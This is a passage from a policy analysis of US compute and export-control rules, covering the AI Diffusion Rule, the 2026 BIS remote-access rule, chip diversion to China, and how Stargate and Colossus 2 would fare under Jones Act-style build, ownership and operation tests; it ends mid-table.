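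The semiconductor condition is probably the closest federal policy has come to a build test for compute, though it was mild and set no fixed percentage. The order's conditions applied only to companies that chose federal land. A developer could avoid them by building on private land in Texas, so the order's effect depended on how much companies wanted the federal sites.

IFP, the think tank behind *Special Compute Zones*, thought the order did too little to speed up permits or relieve the shortage of gas turbines. It criticised the order for insisting on clean power, because it thought gas would have to supply much of the early demand. It also thought the security terms were too weak to stop theft by the best state-backed hackers.

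IFP proposed a more explicit trade. In designated zones for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, the government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In return, AI developers and computing firms would commit to much stronger security. IFP argues that companies underinvest in security because they are racing each other, and one that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers risks falling behind. Reserving the fastest sites for companies that made the commitment would give them a competitive reason to invest in security.

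IFP's cost figures help to explain why speed is a good thing to offer. It put the capital cost of a data centre at about $45,000 per GPU, or $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity at 5 percent of that. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs:

Hardware and buildings = 100,000 × $11,250 = $1.125 billion a year

Electricity = 5 percent of $1.125 billion ≈ $56 million a year

If the finished cluster waited one month for a power connection, the company would lose about $94 million worth of use, which is more than the cluster's electricity bill for a year. A government that can shorten the wait can therefore offer something much more valuable than cheap power.

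In July 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14318 gave companies much of what IFP had wanted to offer them in exchange for new duties. It revoked the Biden order and told agencies to speed up environmental reviews and open federal land for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It dropped the clean-power requirement, as IFP had asked, but also the conditions on American-made chips and model evaluation. Agencies can still write terms into individual leases, but a general bargain is harder to reach now because companies have little reason to accept new duties for faster permits they can already get.

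### The Diffusion Rule's limits on compute abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published the AI Diffusion Rule one day after Biden signed his order. The rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Its stated aims were to keep the largest training clusters in places with a low risk of theft or diversion, and to allow the weights of the best American models abroad only under strict security.

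The licence requirement had large exceptions. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that companies could send chips to 18 allies and partners without individual authorisation. Officials would normally refuse licences for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For most other countries, they would normally approve licences until the country had used up a fixed allocation of chips, and then refuse them.

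Large operators could apply for approved status to avoid the country allocations. A company based in the United States or certain allied countries could become a "universal" operator and build data centres around the world under one authorisation. A company based in any other country that was not embargoed could become a "national" operator, with its own allocation for each host country.

Universal status came with limits on where an operator could put its computing power. An American firm had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any single country in that outer group. For a firm with a million identical chips, the limits would have worked like this:

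| Location | Limit | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50 percent | At least 500,000 |
| All countries outside the US and the 18 allies | At most 25 percent | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of those countries, such as Malaysia | At most 7 percent | At most 70,000 |

If the firm used its full 25% allowance in the outer group, it could put at most another 250,000 chips in allied countries. To build a cluster of 100,000 chips in Malaysia, it would need about 1.43 million chips in total, with at least 714,000 in the United States, or about seven for every chip in Malaysia.

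This quota is closer to a cargo preference that grows with the carrier than to a build test, because the chips could come from Taiwan. Under the Jones Act each ship must qualify, while the Diffusion Rule would have let an American firm expand abroad as long as it expanded faster at home. Nationality still mattered, since a Malaysian operator could not get universal status no matter how well it secured its site.

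Applying such a rule to a cluster with many parties also requires choices that shipping law doesn't. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledges in *Advanced Compute Resources* that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, protect the network and use the compute. It decided that the owner of the chips should apply for approved status.

The Diffusion Rule also covered model weights, which the Jones Act's three tests would not. It would have required authorisation to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more to many countries. A foreign developer that trained such a model on a rented American cluster could have needed permission to send the weights home. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with chips based on American technology. It exempted open-weight models, closed models weaker than the best open ones, and exports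 by companies based in the United States and certain allies, except to embargoed countries.

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The administration said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries that it placed in a second tier. BIS promised a replacement but left the old text in the regulations for another eighteen months.

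### Buying and renting in third countries

Chinese companies got access to restricted chips outside China by buying them through foreign subsidiaries, which American law already restricted, and by renting time on other companies' chips, which was mostly legal.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The requirement applies wherever the company operates, so it covers a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS cited what it called credible reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. The rule moved the 2023 requirement into its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, exporters could argue that the older one no longer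 applied.

Renting was legal because supplying computing capacity over a network did not count as an export. BIS gave this advice in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). No chip crosses a border when a developer in Beijing logs in to a server in Malaysia, so the developer didn't need a workaround like the short railway at Bayside.

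BIS nevertheless saw remote users as a risk. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those that trained powerful models. In May 2025 it warned that giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips for training could require a licence if the models were for weapons or military intelligence. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, with a condition on remote use. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), exporters had to make sure that recipients screened their own customers. The purpose was to keep companies on American prohibited lists, or with ties to foreign militaries, from using the chips remotely. The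 condition resembles Heim and colleagues' idea of the compute provider as verifier, with a Chinese company checking customers for the US government.

Both routes came to public attention in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Selling such servers to Moonshot would have required a licence in any country. If Moonshot only rented the chips in Thailand, the old BIS opinions suggest that the rental was legal, at least for a civilian model, although Kratsios described the conduct as a breach of export rules.

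Rental demand rose again when a tighter rule seemed likely. On 12 November Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Chinese companies were contacting overseas data centres to reserve Nvidia capacity and that a large Chinese cloud provider was considering doing the same. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the rule these companies feared was not yet final. The government released it four days later.

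### The guidance of May 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had dealt with subsidiaries first. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed in response to exporters' questions that the 2023 licence requirement still applied. BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered chips for other customers, but a company based in China still needed a licence in every country outside the United States.

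The guidance created no new duty, and it let genuine data centre operators that otherwise followed the regulations keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice". It did not restrict renting, because the licence requirement depended on who received the chips. A Chinese group that could no longer buy servers for its Malaysian subsidiary could still rent the same servers from a Malaysian company.

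### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies while the public comments on it. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies based in the listed countries to train advanced models on American chips. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.

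The central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre will supply a "significant" volume of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The EU's level 3 also uses a headquarters test, but the November rule uses its test to exclude companies. Unlike the Jones Act, which admits only Americans to the coastal trade, the rule leaves overseas data centres open to customers from everywhere except the listed countries.

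Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

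This is a low threshold. Under the earlier example's assumptions (10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, used at 40 percent of peak), 760 chips would need over ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and about a year to reach the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders had allowed a single buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new limit.

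A customer could try to stay below the threshold by spreading its work across data centres, but it would need about 66 of them to assemble 50,000 chips in batches of 760. The rule partly addresses this by adding together "linked" data centres, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and balance work as a single whole. It is less clear whether sites owned by unrelated companies would count as linked if the customer connected them itself.

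The rule also covers changes of use. If a Malaysian operator imports chips for local customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese developer, the operator needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export. The rule still applies to American chips built into foreign-made servers. Operators that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". For a foreign operator with no business in the United States, losing access to the next generation of chips is probably a more credible threat than a fine.

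Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt. The exemption could matter to Chinese retail and video groups with customers overseas, but it makes the rule harder to apply because an operator would have to know whether a customer was using the chips to run a recommendation system or train a language model. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognise large training runs by their patterns of use, but companies also train recommendation systems, so recognising a training run would not alone show whether it was exempt.

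Another part of the rule still depends on location. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". All five were outside the Diffusion Rule's group of 18 allies, so the new rule brings back a small part of the old worldwide licence requirement. Chips for companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

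The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in those five countries. Amazon can bring chips into Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian rival needs for the same building. This is the part of the rule most like an ownership test, though the rival can still apply for a licence. The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so Amazon would still need a licence to receive chips it planned to rent to a large Chinese developer.

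The rule also limits how chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements can have advanced chips made in third countries. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

### Objections on enforcement

The rule's licence requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows, so it works only if they can find out who their customers are. BIS requires data centres and exporters to investigate whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer. A developer could hide behind an intermediary in a country the rule does not name, or move its headquarters, much as foreign investors in coastal tankers found forms of ownership that the regulations allowed. The definition of a Chinese company is broader than the Jones Act's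 75 percent test, but an operator in Jakarta may lack both the skill and the motive to apply it strictly.

Morrison Foerster also finds several of the government's claims about past rentals "significant but contestable". If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now treats some earlier arrangements as violations, operators can reply that they relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. BIS will therefore have to interpret and enforce a rule it did not write.

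A rule on rented chips has no effect on chips already smuggled into China. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain, estimates that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At the efficiency of the Colossus 2 site, that would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, twice Huawei's output for 2026, though the total would be lower for older chips.

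*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) draws the public part of its evidence from trade statistics. It reports that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan by value than Taiwan records as exports to China. Part of the gap is innocent, because Chinese customs officers record where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

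Their stronger evidence is the average value of servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia. It was $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary machines but fits AI servers, and it rose sharply in 2026. These prices make large-scale diversion likely, but they can't establish the 1.5 gigawatt figure, which rests partly on the firm's private data.

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly going to China. The five-country licence is aimed at this kind of trade. It lets officials examine a buyer before the chips leave, but a buyer with a plausible business plan might still pass.

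### Costs and the effect on Moonshot

Some sellers of Nvidia chips went further than the rule required. They told smaller cloud companies that they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report described in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The rule would have let those cloud companies rent out up to about 760 H100s without a licence, but the sellers presumably found a complete ban less risky and easier to check than counting chips.

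Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks put loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed business may resume once BIS begins to grant licences, and other customers may take some of the capacity. Still, local companies in Malaysia or Thailand with no Chinese customers bear part of the cost.

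The best-known estimate of the effect on a developer is for Moonshot. The company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is the worst case, because the rule allows smaller rentals and case-by-case licences. If the estimate is right, though, Moonshot's progress depends heavily on chips it rents outside China.

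At the same time, American companies were trying to stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the chip restrictions and the effort against distillation as a combined threat. A slower release from Moonshot in 2027 would therefore not by itself show that the chip rule had worked.

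SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and use overseas data centres mainly to answer users' requests. If so, the rule would slow training by pushing it onto scarcer chips, and it would also move training beyond American influence. American officials can pressure a Malaysian operator that wants more Nvidia chips, but they have no such influence over a site in Inner Mongolia full of Huawei chips.

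### What officials could learn about a training run

Most of these measures were meant to deny compute to some companies or to keep it in the United States. They differ widely in what they would let officials learn about a developer training a model, or require it to do.

| Measure | What it mainly depends on | Oversight of training |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141 (revoked July 2025) | Federal land | Security terms; evaluation of models from those sites |
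| Special Compute Zones (proposal) | Location in an American zone | Commitments to protect models from theft |
| Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Location of the chips and headquarters of their owner | Permission to export some closed weights above 10^26 FLOP |
| Guidance of May 2026 | Headquarters of the buyer | None beyond the decision to license the chips |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | Headquarters of the customer; five host countries | Identity of large customers from listed countries |

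The Biden order came closest to overseeing the models, but its evaluation duty applied only to developers that chose to build on federal land. As landlord, the government could write that duty into the lease. Extending it to every large cluster in the country would have needed legislation or some other legal authority.

The government could ask for more in the Special Compute Zones bargain than IFP proposes. IFP argues that keeping clusters at home lets the United States oversee the development of powerful models, but the commitments it describes mainly concern theft, and a model that is well protected from theft can still be dangerous. If the government required advance notice of large training runs and access for testers, as well as security, in exchange for permits, the zones would provide some oversight, at least until a company decided that the permits weren't worth the conditions.

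The November rule also gives BIS information about large Chinese customers, because an operator must disclose them to get a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could require records of compute use as a condition of approval. It could then estimate the size of a customer's runs with the billing method that Heim and colleagues describe. But officials get no comparable information under the rule about an American, British or Emirati developer that trains a much larger model in the same building. A rule based on headquarters is useful against a rival state, but under it officials judge a model's danger by who trained it.

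The November rule also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers outside the country. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Because the control on model weights is gone, the company could also download a closed model it had trained there, which would have required authorisation under the Diffusion Rule. American inspectors could reach such a data centre more easily than any other site where a Chinese developer might train on Nvidia chips.

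## Stargate in Texas and Abu Dhabi: who would pass the tests

American export rules mostly depend on the nationality of one party to a cluster, such as the customer. A three-part rule would require determining the nationality of every layer, which is hard at Stargate's sites. Stargate is the $500 billion data-centre programme that OpenAI launched in January 2025 with Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and MGX, a state-backed investment fund in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites with over 9 gigawatts of planned capacity. Another site is under construction in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

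### Abilene, Texas

The most complete site is at Abilene, on a campus run by the Texas energy company Lancium. Crusoe, an American company, built the eight buildings. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle owns the accelerators and OpenAI uses them.

The first building was running by September 2025. A year later Oracle told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates the last two came into use around the start of November 2026. The site now has 824 megawatts for its computers and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, at an estimated cost of $31.2 billion. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand it, and Microsoft took the adjoining 900-megawatt site with Crusoe.

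The main companies at Abilene are all American, but it isn't obvious which one is the operator. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, names Crusoe, which looks after the buildings. Oracle supplies the machines, and OpenAI decides what they compute. Crusoe can measure the site's power draw, Oracle should know how many accelerators are busy and for how long, and only OpenAI knows what it is training. An operation test applied to Crusoe would ensure that Americans run the building systems, such as cooling, but it wouldn't cover the computing. A government that wanted to estimate the size of a training run would do better to ask Oracle.

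Foreign investors have put money into the companies behind the Abilene site. Crusoe financed the buildings through a joint venture with two American firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, but in 2025 Mubadala Capital, an arm of an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, co-led an investment of about $1.4 billion in Crusoe itself. Hanwha, the Korean group that owns the Philadelphia shipyard, led a funding round for Lancium in 2021. If regulators checked one company at a time, as the Coast Guard does for coastal cargo ships, Abilene would probably pass. The stricter wording for fishing vessels would require adding up the foreign holdings at every level, and the companies don't publish enough information to do that.

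### SoftBank's sites and the joint venture

SoftBank is due to own the hardware at two other Stargate sites, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. Its subsidiary SB Energy is building and operating the Milam County site. In August 2026 OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That campus would be slightly larger than the seven earlier sites combined.

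All of this would fail a 75 percent ownership test unless the law had something like the Jones Act's leasing exception. To qualify for such an exception, OpenAI would have to take over running the site, which data centre tenants don't usually do.

The joint venture that gave Stargate its name would probably fail as well. gentic.news' *Stargate Abilene* lists the venture's owners as OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX, so it could pass only if SoftBank and MGX together owned no more than a quarter of it. At the launch, the partners named SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, as chairman, a post that the Jones Act reserves for a U.S. citizen.

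Abilene may escape this problem. It is apparently outside the joint venture and has no SoftBank involvement, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Cleanview describes Crusoe as building the site for SoftBank too, but heise's account fits better with Oracle's ownership of the chips.

The Lordstown site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn plan to make AI servers. Those servers would count as American under a build test modeled on the Jones Act, as Hanwha's ships do.

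### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Stargate UAE has local owners and American operators. In *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), published on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, the partners announced a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate with Nvidia's GB300 systems. The cluster will be part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. G42 leads the consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

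G42 pays for the buildings in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) names G42's subsidiary Khazna as the developer. G42 probably owns the chips too, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

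In early December 2026, Khazna finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was only then entering commissioning, the testing stage before regular use.

The rest of the project depends on two governments besides the UAE's. Reported export agreements with Washington would let G42 or Oracle, or both, acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Epoch AI expects the first phase to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 100,000 chips of the current Blackwell generation at roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Its median forecast for the full gigawatt is 2.02 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If only 100,000 chips arrived during 2027, each would have to be worth nearly 18 H100s:

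(2,021,000 − 253,000) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 17.7

That is about seven times as powerful as a Blackwell chip, so the forecast implies either a larger allowance or a later date.

In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate's Abu Dhabi campus as a target in a video with a map of the site. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE is redesigning the campus as a network of smaller, hardened sites across the country, some of them possibly underground. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. The completed buildings are on the original campus, so any dispersal would apply to later phases.

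OpenAI may not train models there. The launch announcement promised "low latency inferencing", which means answering users quickly. If that is the main use, an American rule limited to frontier training might not apply to the site.

### Colossus 2 and the origin of the chips

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, looks like the best candidate for passing all three tests. According to Data Center Map, xAI, now part of SpaceX, bought the site in March 2025. SpaceX's AI arm owns the chips and trains on them, and it shares the machines with Anthropic and Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX has since bought. Epoch AI now ranks the site as the largest known AI data centre, with 1,246 megawatts for its computers. Gulf funds, including MGX, invested in xAI before SpaceX acquired it, but probably not enough to exceed a 25 percent limit.

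This arrangement provides uneven oversight. SpaceX rents machines to Anthropic, a rival developer, so it would have a reason to report Anthropic for breaking a rule. But no outside provider could notice what SpaceX trains for itself.

Epoch AI notes that the company put gas turbines to power the site just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there faster. A developer willing to do that would presumably also consider building in another country for a faster permit.

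Colossus 2 would still fail a build test that included its accelerators. It uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, as Abilene does. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and most of their high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

American plants could supply some of the silicon. TSMC produced its first Blackwell wafer in Arizona in October 2025, and it had originally planned for its first factory there to process 20,000 wafers a month. Each Blackwell chip needs two very large pieces of silicon, and about 60 such pieces fit on a wafer. If two thirds of them work, a wafer yields about 20 chips. Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 chips per building at Abilene, or 400,000 in all, so the site would need:

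400,000 ÷ 20 = 20,000 wafers

That is one month's output. Somala and Bye estimate Nvidia's 2026 production at 23 million H100-equivalents, and the factory could supply a little over half of the wafers for these if it made nothing else. But Apple, AMD and others also use the factory, and Nvidia's next generation of chips uses a finer process than it runs.

Packaging and memory are the bottleneck. In late 2025, processors made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them to their memory. Micron, the only American maker of high-bandwidth memory, produced it in Asia. Companies had announced packaging and memory plants in Arizona, Indiana and Idaho, mostly for 2027 or 2028. Until those open, almost no accelerators will be made in America at every stage, so almost no clusters could pass a strict build test.

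Domestic production raises the price of chips less than it raises the price of ships. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost between 5 and 20 percent more than Taiwanese ones. The premium is probably this small because TSMC, the world's best chipmaker, built the factory itself, with American subsidies. A build test that accepted chips made in America by foreign companies would therefore be much cheaper to meet than one that required an American manufacturer.

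### What a test on the building alone would reach

A government could avoid the shortage by treating accelerators as the Coast Guard treats ship engines, and counting only the building. Abilene's figures give a rough idea of how much of the cost this would leave out. At the price of $40,000 for an Nvidia B300 used in the earlier comparison with Huawei:

Chips = 400,000 × $40,000 = $16 billion, or 51 percent of $31.2 billion

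The other half pays for buildings, servers, networks, cooling and power equipment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that Nvidia's products, including networking, took a larger share, about $35 billion of the $50 billion to $60 billion cost of a gigawatt data centre, or 58 to 70 percent. On either estimate, a test that covered everything except the chips would apply to at most half of the spending, and one limited to the building and its power supply would apply to much less.

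A domestic-build test that left out the chips would also change very little. Builders already use local labour for data centres, since nobody can import a finished gigawatt campus the way a carrier could import a ship. The price gap that damaged the coastal fleet would appear only if the test covered the chips. If Abilene's accelerators cost four times the foreign price, as the tanker did, they would come to $64 billion and the whole site to about $79 billion.

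### Strict and lenient tests

The table applies a strict and a lenient form of each test. The tests for the American sites assume a US rule, and those for Stargate UAE assume the same rule in the UAE.

| Test | Abilene | Colossus 2 | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, strict: chips and memory count | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Build, lenient: only the building counts | Passes | Passes | Passes |
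| Ownership, strict: 75 percent domestic at every level | Uncertain, because of foreign stakes in Crusoe and Lancium | Probably passes | Probably passes if G42 owns the chips |
| Ownership, lenient: a foreign owner may lease to a domestic operator | Passes | Passes | Passes if G42 owns the chips |
| Operation, strict: a domestic company runs the machines | Passes | Passes | Fails, because OpenAI and Oracle run them |
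| Operation, lenient: domestic law applies | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Status in late 2026 | All eight buildings probably running | Running and still growing | First two buildings finished, not yet in use |

The strict tests would rule out all three sites. No frontier training would be legal in the United States until the new plants opened, unless Congress granted exemptions. The lenient tests would admit almost any data centre in its own country, so they would give a government almost no power beyond its existing territorial jurisdiction.

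None of the outcomes depends on what OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX trains. The American sites do best on the operation test, but a developer could pass it without telling any official that a training run had started.

If the American rule also covered American developers abroad, OpenAI couldn't train at Stargate UAE. The chips come from Asia, an Emirati company owns the building, and Emirati law applies there. American companies would run the machines, but that would satisfy only part of the operation test.

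### How much foreign compute American companies run

American companies operate a lot of computing power outside the United States. The best public estimate comes from Richardson and colleagues, who surveyed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries. Where it found nothing clear, they used ordinary searches and industry databases. They reviewed every entry by hand and recorded 26 variables for each project.

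They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. Because few projects publish their chip counts, the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
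| Chinese, inside or outside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects accounted for close to half of the investment. Measured by investment, American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. American companies designed the accelerators in every AI project where the accelerators could be identified.

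To estimate Washington's possible legal reach, Richardson and colleagues added this share to the 54 percent of world capacity that Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, places on American soil:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

For AI data centres the same sum gives 80 percent.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The researchers found no operator for 53 percent of projects, and the formula treats all of those as outside American reach. If American companies ran three quarters of the unidentified investment, as they do of the identified part, the reach would be nearly 90 percent. Because the survey asked about sovereign projects, it may also have turned up more government schemes than ordinary commercial clouds, which American companies dominate. But public data on China is thin, and any Chinese capacity the survey missed would lower the figure.

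Foreign companies seem to operate about 49 percent of the investment, not the 53 percent that Richardson and colleagues report in their survey. The higher figure appears to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign, while Chinese operators outside China account for only 1 percent.

The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE existed. Adding that project alone, at Epoch AI's projected cost of $37.9 billion and with OpenAI and Oracle as its operators, would raise the American share from 48 to 53 percent. A few very large sites can change the share substantially, so the 48 percent figure is best treated as a snapshot.

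### If other countries copied the rule

American companies can run so much computing abroad because most countries allow it. An American three-part rule would make it easier for other governments to stop allowing it, and they wouldn't need chip factories to copy the ownership and operation tests. China imposed both tests on Amazon's cloud with little more than a licensing rule, and the EU's proposed act would impose them for sensitive public work.

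If every other country did the same for large data centres, American companies would have to give up surveyed projects worth about $173 billion. The US government's estimated reach would fall from 76 percent of the world's compute to the 54 percent located in the United States.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the Abu Dhabi cluster as one half of a "dual" investment, with Emirati money for Stargate sites in the United States as the other half. A strict American ownership test would block much of that money, and the UAE would then have less reason to let OpenAI and Oracle run machines that G42 probably owns. Developers would lose funding too. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region are discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

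One objection is that this hold is often theoretical. Richardson and colleagues expect Washington to have to negotiate its claims with host governments. If Washington ordered Oracle to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi, Oracle could comply, but the building and probably the chips belong to a company under the UAE's national security adviser, who could bring in other engineers and restart the machines. Threatening to withhold next year's accelerators would be more persuasive, and it would work whoever operated the site.

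Congress has also made little use of its power over American cloud operators. No general American rule requires them to report large training runs, at home or abroad. The CLOUD Act is a tool for criminal investigations and wouldn't alert officials to a run they didn't know about.

The reply is stronger on stopping a run than on detecting one. An American operator could use its billing records to report a customer's compute use without the host government's cooperation, although that government could forbid the disclosure. Those records would also cover chips already installed, which a refusal to export more can't affect. Washington would therefore mainly lose the option of requiring such reports later, and that option matters more if export controls weaken as other countries learn to make their own chips.

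## Training runs spread over several sites: what a shipping-style rule would cover

A shipping-style rule for compute would have to name the activity it reserved for domestic clusters. The Jones Act reserves the carriage of goods between two American points and does not cover foreign trade, but AI work is harder to divide into domestic and foreign. A developer can train a model in one country and run it for users in another, and some companies now train a single model across several sites.

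### Domestic traffic and imported models

Answering users' questions fits the shipping pattern best. When a data centre in Ohio answers a question from someone in Texas, both are in the United States, like the two ports for a cargo shipped from Houston to New York. A law could reserve that traffic for domestic clusters, and officials could enforce it fairly easily, because the provider knows where its machines are and roughly where its customers are.

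Training a model is more like manufacturing goods than shipping them, and the Jones Act doesn't regulate where goods are made. A Japanese car that lands in Los Angeles may go on to Honolulu as long as a qualifying ship carries it. A model trained abroad and copied to a server in Virginia is an import, like the car. The table applies the Act's logic literally to some common cases.

| Activity | Shipping equivalent | Reserved for domestic clusters? |
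|---|---|---|
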